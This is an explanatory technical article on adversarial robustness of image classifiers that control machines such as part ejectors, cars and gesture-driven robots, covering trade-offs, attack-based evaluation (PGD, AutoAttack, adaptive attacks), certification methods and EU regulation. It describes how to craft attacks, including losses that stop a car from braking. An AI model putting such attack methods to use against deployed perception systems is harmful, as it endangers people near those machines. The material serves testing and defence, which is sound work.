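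Too little data can lower accuracy even where a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. Wang and colleagues analyse a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, because its errors in the separate dimensions mostly cancel. An attacker can exploit all these errors at once, so robustness requires more examples. Adding unlabelled examples in proportion to √d closes the gap between the theoretical lower limits on ordinary and adversarial error. The result supports collecting more data, but a factory can't use it to calculate how much it needs, because real images don't form such tidy clouds.

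Network size also affects accuracy. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the drop in accuracy from mixed training with one set of layers shrank from 3.2 points for ResNet-50 to 1.4 for ResNet-200. The large EfficientNet gained accuracy under the same training, so architecture seems to matter too.

Adversarial training can also require too wide a margin around some images. Suppose a sound part has a reading of 100 and a faintly cracked one has a reading of 106. Standard training puts the threshold at 103. With a budget of 8, an altered sound part can reach 108. If sound parts are far more common, training may move the threshold above 108 so that they are still classified correctly, and the ejector then misses the cracked part even when its image is unaltered. With a budget of 2, a threshold of 103 still classifies both parts correctly.

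Wang and colleagues address this problem by using weaker perturbations on images near the decision boundary. With their full method, a ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of 83.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.9% for PGD training, and robust accuracy rose too. They compare the method only with other forms of adversarial training. Bunzel's reference figure for a standard ResNet-18 is 93.0%, so the method recovers less than a tenth of the clean accuracy lost with PGD training.

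Other recent work also attributes the loss to hard images. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) identifies misclassified and low-confidence images as the main cause in single-step training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, for a simplified two-class problem, that adding hard examples to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard test images but lowers robust accuracy on them. An engineer could therefore raise robust accuracy by giving hard examples less influence, but in inspection these are often the faint defects the machine is meant to find.

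Part of the loss in accuracy is evidently avoidable. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes some of it to features that are hard to learn through adversarial training, and reports improving accuracy on both clean and adversarial images by redesigning the training labels. These explanations are compatible, and none of the experiments separates their contributions, but they suggest different remedies. More data, a larger network or gentler treatment of hard images may help, unless the classifier depends on information that the attacker can erase.

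### A proof for control through a camera

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that a related trade-off exists in the software that turns camera measurements into an estimate of a machine's state. Their system has a state x, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and a camera measurement y:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + w(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + v(t)$$

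Here w is random disturbance of the motion and v is measurement noise with covariance R. A filter predicts the next state and corrects its prediction with the new measurement:

$$\hat x(t+1) = A\,\hat x(t) + K\big[y(t+1) - C A\,\hat x(t)\big]$$

The gain K sets how strongly the filter trusts the camera. Al Makdah and colleagues define the error P(K) as the expected squared error of the estimate after the filter has settled, and the sensitivity S(K) as the rate at which this error grows with the measurement noise. They then look for the lowest sensitivity that a filter can have if its error must stay below a limit δ:

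$$S^*(\delta) = \min_K\, S(K) \quad \text{subject to } P(K)\le\delta$$

By the theorem, S* falls strictly as δ rises from the error of the Kalman filter, the most accurate filter, to that of a filter that ignores the camera. At each solution, any change to K that lowers the sensitivity raises the error. The Kalman filter is therefore the most sensitive of these optimal filters.

A system with a single number as its state makes this concrete. Let A = 0.9, C = 1, and both noise variances be 1. Then the error grows in a straight line with the measurement noise:

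| Gain K | Error at noise variance 1 | Sensitivity | Error at noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (Kalman filter) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.83 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1.41 |

The more cautious filter does worse in the conditions the engineer designed the system for. It does better once the noise variance exceeds about 1.74, as might happen when it starts to rain.

The proof assumes a linear system with known dynamics, Gaussian noise and a constant gain. In simulations of a vehicle following a path, the trade-off also appeared in the control error. It persisted when the researchers replaced Gaussian noise with perception errors from CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear and rainy weather.

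Robustness here means a small response to a change in the noise statistics, averaged over all the noise that might occur. Al Makdah and colleagues distinguish this from the worst change to the pixels of one image, so their theorem doesn't show that adversarial training must make a classifier less accurate. The theorem is more relevant to fog and dirty lenses. It also suggests an easier remedy for some machines, because an engineer can make the filter after the camera more conservative without retraining the network.

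### Robust networks and human perception

A classifier can do well on photographs and still give confident labels to images that mean nothing to people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured in how many directions the samples vary:

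$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The λ<sub>j</sub> are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the region the network assigns to each class fills nearly the whole space of images, so every picture lies close to another class's region. Across 18 networks, d fell as robust accuracy rose, though it was still about 250 for the most robust ones.

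The 90% threshold selects more extreme images from a robust network than from a standard one, which may account for part of the drop in d. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident in their correct CIFAR-10 labels, while standard networks often exceed 95%. Because of this lower confidence, if a machine is designed to stop when its classifier is unsure, an engineer has to reset the stopping threshold after adversarial training, or the machine may stop at most ordinary images.

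*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust networks sort images as people do. The researchers adjusted the inputs of an image generator until two robust ImageNet networks confidently gave the resulting picture different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures. The four networks tested agreed with individual people in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, whereas the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases.

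The average is about 50% by design, because the two networks always disagree and every human choice therefore matches exactly one of them. None of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people in 67.3% of cases on average, while people agreed with one another in 81.3%. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more often.

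All these networks were trained on perturbations of at most 4/255, so adversarial training covered only images very close to the training photographs. The generated pictures are further away, and the training does not directly constrain how the networks classify them. A robust classifier may therefore still judge an unfamiliar kind of defect quite differently from a human inspector.

### The comparison to run before adopting the method

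An engineer should train three versions of the same network on the same images with the same ordinary augmentation. One gets standard training, one gets random perturbations, and one gets adversarial inputs, starting with a limit on the perturbation of 1 or 2 brightness steps and a mix of clean and altered images. All three should get the same total computation and tuning effort. Without the version with random perturbations, the engineer can't tell whether the attack itself contributed anything.

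The test images, like the held-out images used during training, should come from separate days, and they should include the dirt, glare and misplaced parts that the machine will encounter. Overall accuracy is a poor score here because a classifier that passes every part is 99% accurate if 1% of parts are defective. Missed defects and needless ejections need separate counts, as do missed obstacles and needless braking in a vehicle.

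Measuring a small difference in accuracy requires many test images. If exactly one of two networks is right on m of n test images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of at most √m/n. With m = 30 and n = 1,000, this is 0.55 points, so a gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance. With m = 300 and n = 10,000, it is 0.17 points, and the same gain is unlikely to be chance. Several training runs are also necessary, because a single run may do well by chance.

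Where nobody can tamper with what the camera sees, the engineer should adopt adversarial training only if it clearly beats both other versions on these images. Where an attack is plausible, the engineer also needs the robust accuracy of each version. Let C be the loss in clean accuracy, G the gain in accuracy under attack, and k the cost of an error under attack relative to an ordinary error. Adversarial training pays off if the share of images under attack exceeds

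$$p^* = \frac{C}{C + kG}$$

Salvatore and colleagues report 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy for a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD and measured 87.5% clean accuracy and 51.0% robust accuracy. At these accuracies, if all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces total harm only when more than one image in eight is adversarial. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one in 70.

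## Testing the classifier before it controls a machine

The break-even share of attacked images depends on robust accuracy, and testing with a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes such measurements as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. Testing therefore begins with attacks much stronger than those used in training. The next step is to prove robustness where the network allows it, and then to test the whole machine.

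The engineer should test exactly what the machine will run, with the same weights, cropping and number format. Compressing a network to 8-bit integers for a small controller introduces rounding steps whose slope is zero almost everywhere, which can make a gradient attack fail without making the classifier safer.

### More steps, then AutoAttack

The first test is PGD with many more steps than in training and several random starts. The engineer keeps doubling the steps and the starts until accuracy stops falling. Reznik and colleagues give figures for four ImageNet networks that had trained against only three PGD steps, with a budget of 4/255:

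| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD with 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Even 100 steps overstate the accuracy of the ResNet by at least 4.3 points. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain part of the problem. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few steps, so further steps achieve little. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks whose settings the tester doesn't have to choose:

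1. Auto-PGD takes 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best image so far.
2. A targeted Auto-PGD aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, using a different loss.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a target class, again for nine classes. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
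4. Square Attack runs its random search for 5,000 queries, without any gradient.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly after all four attacks. Running them takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, far too many for training.

The second attack needs its own loss because cross-entropy fails on very confident networks. Take the scores 2, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, tree and empty road, which give a loss of 0.41. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no label, but the loss falls to about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, and the computer may round its gradient to zero. Croce and Hein use a ratio of score differences, shown here in its untargeted form:

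$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z<sub>y</sub> is the score of the correct class, and z<sub>(1)</sub> and z<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. The value stays at −0.5 after the multiplication. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7%, while the targeted attack with the new loss cut it to 41.2%.

This loss needs at least three class scores, and its targeted form needs four, so neither works for an ejector whose classifier has only two classes, "sound" and "defective". The engineer can instead use the plain difference between the two scores, which doesn't flatten out as cross-entropy does.

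Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. All but one had lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack is a popular benchmark because of its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. The robust models that Bunzel compared have a mean accuracy under AutoAttack of 53.4% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 46.7% on ImageNet with 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.3%.

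### Signs of false robustness

Misleading gradients can hide harmful inputs from PGD. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this effect in seven of nine defences from one leading conference. They got around six of the seven completely and the other partly. They list five warning signs:

| Sign | Why a sound test should not produce it |
|---|---|
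| One large step causes more errors than many small ones | The small steps have more chances to correct their direction |
| An attack without gradients beats the gradient attacks | Access to the gradient only adds information |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could swap in a picture of another class |
| Sampling 100,000 random points finds errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient should lead to such points more quickly |
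| A much larger budget hardly causes more errors | The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one |

One defence keeps only the largest outputs of each network layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image make the scores jump. Its inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, but random search reduced it further, to 20.4%, which is the second sign in the table. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. FAB alone found no additional errors, so an engineer who had used only FAB would have reported the clean accuracy of 79.3% as robust accuracy.

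The unlimited-budget test is the easiest to run and should come first. If accuracy doesn't fall to zero, the attack is faulty, and its results at smaller budgets can't be trusted. Passing all five checks is weaker evidence than failing one, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not cover every case.

### Attacks built for one system

AutoAttack is a minimum test, because its designers couldn't anticipate every defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used attacks tailored to each defence, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences it examined. The inventors of nearly all thirteen had tried adaptive attacks of their own, often by reusing one that had broken an older defence. The paper concludes that nobody can automate the design of these attacks, although most of the successful ones simply used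 gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

They recommend attacking the whole chain, including any step that cleans or compresses the picture before it reaches the network. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can pass the gradient back unchanged, as in the attacks through a printer and camera. For random steps, the attacker averages the gradient, as in the search over random views. The chain should also include any second network meant to detect manipulated images, because the attacker has to fool both networks with the same picture.

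An attack's loss should rise only when the attack gets closer to making the classifier's final answer wrong. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, by Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), studies a defence that gives every class a dummy twin and trains the network to put adversarial images into the twin of the correct class. The program then translates the twin back into the correct label. AutoAttack lowers the score of the correct class, which tends to push the image into that class's twin, so the final answer stays right. On CIFAR-10, the defence's accuracy was 58.6% under AutoAttack but 29.5% under an attack that lowered the scores of both the correct class and its twin.

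Many machines have such twins without anyone having planned a defence, because several labels lead to the same movement. Let B be the set of labels that make a car brake. The attacker should then lower

$$m = \max_{i\in B} z_i - \max_{j\notin B} z_j$$

which becomes negative exactly when the car doesn't brake. The engineer should also run the attack in reverse, to find perturbations that make the car brake for nothing, and include any safe mode as a possible target. A perturbation that keeps a production line in safe mode for an hour causes no wrong label but may still be expensive.

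### Carrying bounds through the network

Attacks can only lower the upper limit on robust accuracy. A proof supplies a lower limit, and the true value lies between the two:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The simplest proof method is interval bound propagation. Instead of one value for each input, the program carries the lowest and highest value the input could have. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the calculation in terms of a box's centre and size. With centre c, half-width r, weights W and offset b, one linear layer gives

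$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A layer that replaces negative values with zero does the same to both ends of each interval. The program repeats this layer by layer until it has an interval for every class score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed perturbation changes the label.

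For the updated four-input ejector classifier, the interval is centred on the defective part's score of 0.63, and its half-width is 0.22, the largest shift possible with a budget of 8/255. The score therefore stays between 0.41 and 0.85. Both ends are positive, so the ejector fires under any perturbation within this budget. The same calculation proves that it fires for any budget up to about 23 brightness steps. Each defective part needs its own calculation.

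The interval is exact here because there is only one linear layer. In deeper networks it becomes wider than the true range. Suppose a first layer makes two copies of a reading between 0.4 and 0.6, and a second layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the interval method returns −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the copies as independent. Such errors accumulate over many layers until the bounds are too wide to prove anything about the output.

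Better verifiers use tighter bounds and split difficult cases into smaller ones, for instance by whether a particular unit's output is zero. They can settle every case in principle, but the time needed can grow exponentially. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran such a verifier on ordinary adversarially trained networks. For each network, it failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. One of these networks still kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the failed proofs don't mean that the networks are fragile.

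Engineers have to train a network for usable proofs. The program computes a loss from the worst ends of the intervals, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and combines it with a loss on PGD images. Melis and colleagues take the target for the PGD part from a robust teacher network. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their network has a certified accuracy of 35.8% and an accuracy of 36.7% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. Its clean accuracy is lower than the teacher's, at 53.7% compared with 73.6%.

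### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below R can change the winner:

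$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here p<sub>A</sub> is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, p<sub>B</sub> is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Setting p<sub>B</sub> to 1 − p<sub>A</sub> simplifies this to R = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>). According to *Position* (2025), guarantees of this type have outperformed those derived from differential privacy.

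The proof asks which network, among all those that give the winning label with probability p<sub>A</sub>, would suffer most from a perturbation δ. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For this classifier, the perturbation lowers the probability to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>). Every other network does at least as well.

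Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cracked". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 98.65%, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.21, or about 0.55. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, that is a Euclidean distance of 141 steps. Within this radius, an attacker could change one value by nearly 141 steps, 1,000 values by about 4.5 each, or all 150,528 values of a colour picture by 0.36 each. To cover the usual attack budget of 8 steps per value across the whole picture, R would have to be 12.2.

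More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides detail. A σ of 0.25 is 64 brightness steps, so a hairline crack with a contrast of 12 steps can't be distinguished in any single pixel and is recognisable only if it is long. The network also has to train on noisy pictures, or its votes on noisy copies of an image disagree more and the radius shrinks.

In the Bosch patent application on smoothing, by Cohen, Schmidt and Kolter, the actuator goes into safe mode when R falls below a threshold, which may depend on "a quantity characterizing noise" in the sensor signal. The camera can also zoom in on the doubtful region, or the system can send the picture to a remote server where a human expert labels it. The threshold varies greatly with the noise quantity chosen. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 brightness steps has a total length of about 3.0 over the whole picture, far above the 0.55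 in the example, so using that length as the threshold would keep the machine in safe mode permanently. Using the standard deviation of a single pixel, 0.008, would let almost every picture through, and neither threshold corresponds to what an attacker can do.

Time is the other obstacle for a controller. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify an ImageNet picture, which took 110 seconds. Voting on 100 copies without computing a radius took 0.15 seconds. This just fits into the 200 milliseconds between the belt's camera and ejector, but the vote was too close to give an answer for 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. The engineer has to decide what the ejector does when there is no answer, and an attacker may try to cause such cases.

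Certifying test pictures overnight is practical, but the guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies, so a machine that runs the bare network once per picture to save time has no guarantee. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy copies with a calculation based on a single forward pass, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small computers. They argue that the guarantee still holds. But the calculation assumes that the network is nearly linear around the picture, and the confidence interval doesn't include the error from that assumption, so the certified radius is better treated as an estimate.

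### A cheap check against patches

For some networks, proving that a patch cannot change the classification takes hardly longer than the classification itself. *Device and Method for Classifying Images* (2023), another Bosch application, describes a network in which each output depends on only a small area of the picture, for example 17 by 17 pixels. Each area gives every class a vote of 0 or 1, and a class's score is the sum of its votes. A patch can change only the votes of areas that it touches. If it can touch at most N areas, it can lower the winner's score by at most N and raise the runner-up's by at most N, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 2N votes.

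If the areas lie 8 pixels apart, a patch 20 pixels wide can touch at most five areas in each direction, or 25 in total. If "defective" then gets 400 votes and "sound" gets 340, the result counts as proved because the lead of 60 exceeds 50. With areas of 33 by 33 pixels, the patch can touch 49, and the required lead rises to 98. Smaller areas make proofs easier but give the network less context for recognising an object. No such method can help when the patch can cover the whole defect. The inventors report no accuracy figures.

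### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The smoothing results below come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), whose experiments include an earlier method that cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model before classifying them. The per-pixel results come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

| Images and perturbation | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
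|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | Intervals with a robust teacher | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | Intervals with a robust teacher | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | SortNet, a special architecture | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 per pixel | Intervals with a robust teacher | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
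| ImageNet, Euclidean distance 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet, Euclidean distance 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

Smoothing has improved considerably since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a distance of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Sun and colleagues' new method adds a second smoothed network that chooses the noise level for each picture. It certifies 17.0% at a distance of 2.0, where the network with a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies none, but it certifies slightly fewer pictures at shorter distances. Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture took 22.6 seconds on a fast graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

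For per-pixel budgets, certified accuracy is far lower than accuracy measured under attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the comparison is 40.4%, while the best network in Bunzel's collection is 75.3% accurate under AutoAttack. An inspection task with two classes and a fixed camera may be much easier to certify than CIFAR-10. Networks that classify short lists of sensor readings are probably the best candidates for certification, because they can be small enough for an exact verifier.

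### From labels to movements

An image test measures how often a classifier mislabels pictures, but the damage from those errors depends on when they occur. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, its camera records 30 pictures a second, and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the first correct label and then slow the car at 8 m/s². The car travels 16.2 metres between that label and stopping, so the classifier can miss the first eight pictures without a collision. If it misses the first twenty, the car hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. Twenty misses after the first correct label would do no harm if the brakes stay on once triggered.

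Engineers often require several matching labels in a row before the machine acts. If a classifier wrongly reports a pedestrian in one picture out of 1,000, it does so 108 times an hour. Requiring three such labels in a row reduces this to about once in 9,300 hours if the errors are independent, but it doesn't help when the classifier keeps mislabeling a shadow that stays in view for a second. Waiting for three labels also delays all necessary braking by two pictures, out of the eight that the car could safely miss.

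The final test runs the complete loop of camera, classifier, control program and actuator, first in simulation and then on the real machine. The engineer records collisions and their speeds, the smallest distance to an obstacle, needless activations per hour, completed tasks and time spent in safe mode. The last two measurements are needed because a robot can avoid collisions by staying still.

The engineer needs to compare the runs under attack with runs of the same scene without a patch, and with runs that use a patch of the same size and position but with random colours. The random patch is needed because any sheet of paper can block the camera's view or reflect the sun. After every retraining, the engineer has to optimise the adversarial patch again for the new weights.

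### How many runs

A small number of test runs can't show that crashes are rare. If n independent runs produce no crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is about 3/n, so 30 runs without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of one in ten. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a crash. In practice, this requires simulation, plus enough runs on the real machine to check that the simulator behaves like it.

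Comparing two classifiers takes fewer runs if the difference between them is large. If one completes nine of ten tasks under attack and the other completes two of ten, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference between completion rates of 80% and 70% takes about 290 runs with each classifier. Ten runs from the same start position under the same lighting give much less information than runs in ten different scenes, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

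Measuring the rate of false activations also takes a large sample. If a belt carries 100,000 sound parts a day and the classifier wrongly ejects 0.1% of them, 100 parts are lost daily. Measuring this rate to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 100 false ejections, or a full day of production. The engineer can count these errors safely by running the new classifier alongside the old one, with the new one's output disconnected from the ejector.

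### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it is measured. The article covers the two aims of adversarial training in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and requires, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples or model evasion, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article specifies no attack, budget or minimum robust accuracy, so the provider must choose and justify these.

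An amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

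The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A camera that stops a press when a hand comes near has a safety function, while an ejector that sorts castings usually doesn't. It is unclear from the wording whether a network with frozen weights still counts as self-evolving. Manufacturers also have to check whether Article 15 of the amended AI Act applies to their machine directly or only through machinery law.

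Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars that need type approval. Instead, the EU is to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks, and the standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do so. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a classifier missing a pedestrian in low sun, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles.

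A sticker on a stop sign is hard to classify as either a security or a safety problem, because the attacker never touches the car's software, yet the hazard comes from deliberate manipulation. A manufacturer with separate security and safety teams has to decide which of them tests for it.

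## Results on mobile robots and vehicles

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* and note that static benchmarks rarely capture how attacks affect autonomous systems. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues tested adversarial training on a physical robot and concluded that it made the robot perform worse. Several of them re-examined this conclusion a year later.

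### A robot that obeys gestures

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser beam. An operator switches it on with one gesture and off with another. While it is on, it follows the operator from about one metre away. A ResNet50 labels each camera image "enable", "disable" or "idle", and this label switches the mode. A second network turns the lidar readings into one of seven movements.

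The researchers retrained the last few layers of a ResNet50 with ImageNet weights on 1,825 pictures, using FGSM with budgets of 0, 1 and 2 brightness steps. They tested each version in seven scenarios, including an operator in a surgical mask, direct sunlight and a drive out of a garage, and counted the misread gestures that switched the robot's mode.

| Training budget | Accuracy on altered training images | Clean validation accuracy | Misread gestures |
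|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

With an adversarial training budget of 1, the robot made no more errors than with standard training. With a budget of 2, it made nine times as many, and they occurred in all seven scenarios. But with the standard network, changing each pixel by 2 steps, which people can't see, turned a stop command into a start command.

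The network with a budget of 2 had barely learned its task. About 45% of the pictures in the dataset show no command, so a classifier that always outputs "idle" would beat the network's 32.5% accuracy on altered images. This is probably because the researchers retrained only the last few layers, to avoid overfitting. The earlier layers came from standard training, so small pixel changes can alter their output a lot, and the last layers may be unable to correct this. The 18 errors are therefore better evidence about failed adversarial training than about the drawbacks of successful training.

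### Safety-domain training

For the lidar network, Lechner and colleagues replaced the small neighbourhood around each training input with a larger region, called a safety domain, in which the network must never make a certain mistake. For n training inputs and k safety domains D<sub>i</sub> with required labels z<sub>i</sub>, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_i} L(\theta, x, z_i)\right]$$

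The weight λ sets how much the worst case counts. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the first sum is empty and each domain contains the inputs within the budget around one training input.

The robot must not drive forward when something is directly in front of it. At level 1, a safety domain contains every scan in which three neighbouring front rays measure at most 20 centimetres and all other rays at most 3 metres. At level 2, only one front ray has to measure at most 20 centimetres. Level 3 also raises the limit for the other rays to 4 metres. The researchers used interval bound propagation to prove that the network never chooses a forward movement in these domains.

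| Safety level | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

An attack could make the standard network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The other three networks were immune to this but couldn't get around boxes or through a narrow hallway.

The level 3 network probably satisfied the safety rule by never driving forward. The seven movements are equally common in the data, and three of them go forward. A network that avoided these three and got everything else right would score 4/7, or 57.1%, and this network's training accuracy was 57.3%.

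A line of ordinary code could enforce the same rule by blocking forward commands whenever a front ray measures less than 20 centimetres. The standard network could then keep its better driving performance, provided no scenario requires it to pass that close to an object. The code would also work in a large hall, where the guarantee from training no longer holds once any other ray measures more than 3 or 4 metres. Safety-domain training would be more useful for dangers that are hard to express as a rule, such as a pedestrian in a camera image, but in those cases the safety domain is just as hard to define.

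### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues also developed a theory of which inputs the errors affect. A transient error affects a single input, while the network handles nearby inputs correctly. A systematic error affects every input. A conditional error affects one region of inputs on average, while the network performs well on other inputs.

They prove that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. Training continues until the highest loss in any safety domain is at most δ. The theorem assumes that the total training loss stays above δ and that the loss on new data is no lower than the training loss. It follows that

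$$\mathbb{E}\big[L \,\big|\, x \in \textstyle\bigcup_i D_i\big] \;\le\; \delta \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L \,\big|\, x \notin \textstyle\bigcup_i D_i\big]$$

This conclusion differs little from the assumptions. It means that the larger errors are outside the safety domains, but doesn't show that training on those domains increased them. Showing that would also require assuming that retraining adds no errors of its own and that distant training examples don't affect each other.

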